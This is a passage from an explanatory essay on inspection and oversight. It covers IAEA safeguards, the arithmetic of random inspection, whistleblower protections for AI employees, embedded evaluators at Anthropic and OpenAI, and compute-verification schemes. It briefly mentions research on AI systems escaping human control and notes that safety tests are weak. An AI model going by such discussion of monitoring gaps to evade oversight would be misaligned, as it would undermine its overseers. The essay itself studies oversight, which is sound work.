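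The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which each country can choose to adopt. A government that adopts it must also declare its uranium mines, its research on making nuclear fuel, its factories for enrichment equipment and every building at a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and can wipe surfaces to test for uranium particles, which are very hard to clean away completely. They now look for undeclared sites as well as missing material.

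More than 140 countries have adopted the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Soon after South Korea did so in 2004, its government admitted that scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. Countries with more to hide can stay out. Syria had not adopted the protocol when Israel bombed a building there in 2007, and the IAEA, which had known nothing about the building, later judged that it was very likely a reactor. Iran began applying the protocol in 2016 and stopped in 2021. Even where the protocol applies, inspectors have to know roughly where to look.

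### The arithmetic of random inspection

Inspectors can rarely visit every site, but they can choose sites at random. Suppose a company has 200 sites, 5 of them break the rules, and inspectors visit 20 a year. The chance that the first bad site is not visited is 180/200. If it is not, the chance that the second is also not visited is 179/199, and so on. Multiplying the five fractions gives 0.587, so the inspectors have a 41 per cent chance of visiting at least one bad site in a year. If they draw 20 sites afresh each year, the chance of visiting at least one over four years is 1 − 0.587⁴, or 88 per cent.

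| What the inspectors face | Chance of finding a violation in one year | In four years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bad sites out of 200 | 41% | 88% |
| Only 1 bad site | 10% | 34% |
| 5 bad sites, but inspectors recognise a violation only half the time | 23% | 64% |
| 5 bad sites, but advance warning lets managers hide four violations in five | 10% | 33% |
| 5 bad sites, and inspectors return to the same 20 sites every year | 41% | 41% |
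| 5 bad sites, none of them on the inspectors' list | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows what happened in Iraq before 1991. If inspectors skipped sites they had already visited, their four-year chance would rise from 88 to 92 per cent, but a manager whose site was inspected in the first year would know he was safe from inspection for the next three.

Inspection deters a violation if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than the gain. Suppose breaking the rules for four years brings in 10 million dollars, which the company keeps even if it is caught, and the penalty is 20 million. With fresh random visits the expected penalty is 17.6 million, so cheating is unprofitable. Cheating becomes profitable if inspectors announce their visits, which lowers the expected penalty to 6.7 million, or if they arrive unannounced but the regulator collects only half the fines it is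 owed, which lowers it to 8.8 million.

The size of the penalty can matter more than the number of inspections. New York's $1 million limit on a first fine, for example, would not by itself deter a company that stood to gain $2 million, even if it were certain to be caught. If a ruler would lose more by leaving office than by being caught, inspections are useful mainly for warning others, and only if the warning reaches people who can still stop him.

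### Protected informants

Inspectors choose sites from a list, and informants can tell them which sites are missing from it. Protecting informants matters most when few people know a secret, because small groups are the most likely to keep it.

California's SB 53 has protected some AI developers' employees since January 2026, and European Union whistleblower rules have covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

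| | California | European Union | Grassley's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, serious dangers to the public or national security, and security flaws that could let someone steal the technology |
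| Who they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act | The employer or the authorities, and the public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a supervisor |

California also requires the largest developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. An older state law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the authorities.

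Suppose an engineer learns that three executives are keeping the company's strongest model for their own use. They have probably broken no law, and California's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover what they are doing. She would have a stronger claim to protection if the company had lied to a regulator about the model. Grassley's bill might protect her if she could convince a court that there was a serious danger to national security. If the company is publicly traded, federal law protects her for reporting that it misled investors, but that is a different complaint from reporting the executives' private use of the model.

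California's law protects disclosures to certain recipients, but outside evaluators are not among them. This gap may already have affected the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Either way, employees who saw the dismissals have a reason to say less to evaluators.

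Informants can also be wrong. The 1991 defector was right about Iraq's enrichment equipment, but another Iraqi, code-named Curveball, invented the mobile weapons laboratories that the American government cited before invading in 2003. Monitors should use an informant's account to decide where to look, and base any accusation on what they find there.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Sam Altman quickly promised the same at OpenAI, but negotiating the terms took longer. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted time to fix what assessors found before the assessors published it. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access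 In AI Safety Push*, both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets.

Evaluators used to work under much weaker terms. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to share its findings outside the companies.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce gives its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

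| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected released and unreleased models, with training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with selected tests and transcripts |
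| What they can publish | Findings without Anthropic's approval, subject to narrow redactions that METR can publicly question | Two reports, subject to redactions, with nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | A report on released models only, subject to redactions |

OpenAI's pilots fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must tell OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for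 this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The most serious limit for monitoring concentrated power is that Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses, which the public reporting rules also do not cover. Transluce will give its full findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, so the public would depend on that committee to act on anything alarming.

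Anthropic's redactions show how much a company can withhold even when it grants generous access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, though METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR could also disagree with the company publicly, which made its evaluation more than a formality. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

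Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as accepting that they make METR's work harder to check, but arguing that publishing what drives the speedup would help others go faster too. He also says that this study began before the September pledge and is separate from it, so it does not show how the new arrangement works. Cotra (2026) argues for disclosure in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She says nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so auditors have no standard to apply, and scientists cannot develop one from private judgements. Both are probably right about some of the evidence. Publishing a recipe for faster training may be dangerous, but publishing the number of people who can use an unreleased model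 would not help others train faster.

The companies also choose who evaluates them. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. As Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, the two already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no payment but accepts access and free use of models, and a company can decline to invite it back. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, have a right of entry under a treaty, and a government that wants to end that right has to do so publicly.

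Even complete access would not settle everything, because AI safety tests are poor. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to get results that mean much outside the test setting. Questions about power are often simpler. For example, an evaluator can read the access records to find out who can use a model and for what.

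### Checking an AI agreement between states

Governments might agree to limit how much compute anyone uses to train a model. Researchers have proposed checking such a limit much as inspectors check uranium. Advanced chips suit this kind of inspection fairly well because very few factories can make them, and large numbers of them need big buildings and a lot of electricity.

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that chips could keep occasional records of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and compare the records with the training history the developer had declared. They could check that history by repeating short stretches of the training. If a secret training run used 1,000 of a country's 100,000 registered chips, inspecting 300 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 1,000. Random sampling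 detects a large violation spread over many chips much more easily than one hidden at a few sites.

The scheme assumes that nobody can alter the records on the chips and that every chip is on the register. Smugglers already move many chips, so inspectors could check the declared ones and miss forbidden training elsewhere, as inspectors in Iraq missed work at undeclared sites. The chips also do ordinary commercial work, so a government would worry that foreign inspectors might copy its companies' models.

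A treaty right to inspect can also go unused. Since 1997, the Chemical Weapons Convention has let any member demand a short-notice inspection of another, but no member did so in the first 25 years. Such a demand amounts to an accusation, and the government making it may be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. An AI agreement would therefore do better to rely on routine random visits, which don't imply an accusation.

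### What a refusal means

North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had extracted plutonium only once. Inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times, and satellite images pointed to two sites that might hold waste from the extraction. When the IAEA asked to visit them in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

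Iraq obstructed inspectors for years after 1991, and the American and British governments took this as a sign that it still had banned weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that Iraq had not revived its nuclear programme and had destroyed its chemical stocks long before. They concluded that Saddam Hussein had kept others unsure whether he had such weapons, partly to deter Iran. Obstruction made up much of the case against Iraq, whereas in North Korea inspectors asked to see particular places because they had physical evidence that contradicted the government's account.

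AI companies can have better reasons than Saddam's for limiting access. Evaluators can be hacked. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Supervising visitors also takes up employees' time and can delay a release. Lawyers for a company facing a lawsuit want fewer new documents about its failures, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California was suing OpenAI by the time the company announced its pilots.

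As with missing statistics, a refusal is informative only if innocent actors would seldom refuse. Suppose a monitor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company is hiding something important. If 70 per cent of companies with something to hide would refuse her, and so would 40 per cent of the others, a refusal raises the chance only to 30 per cent. Now suppose she offers to work in the company's offices, on its computers, and to let it redact design details. If only 10 per cent of innocent companies would still refuse, and the rate among those with something to hide stays at 70 per cent, a refusal raises the chance to 64 per cent. So before she draws any conclusion from a refusal, she should find out what the company fears and address as many of those fears as she can.

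Partial refusals can be more useful than complete ones because the pattern of refusals can suggest what a company wants to hide. Transluce will publish what it asked OpenAI for and what the company declined. If OpenAI approves every request about released models and declines every request about internal ones, general security concerns will not explain the pattern well, particularly since Anthropic has already let METR see unreleased models. A company that refuses an evaluator can still be subpoenaed, and California's lawsuit may force OpenAI to hand over records that none of its four assessors could have asked to publish.
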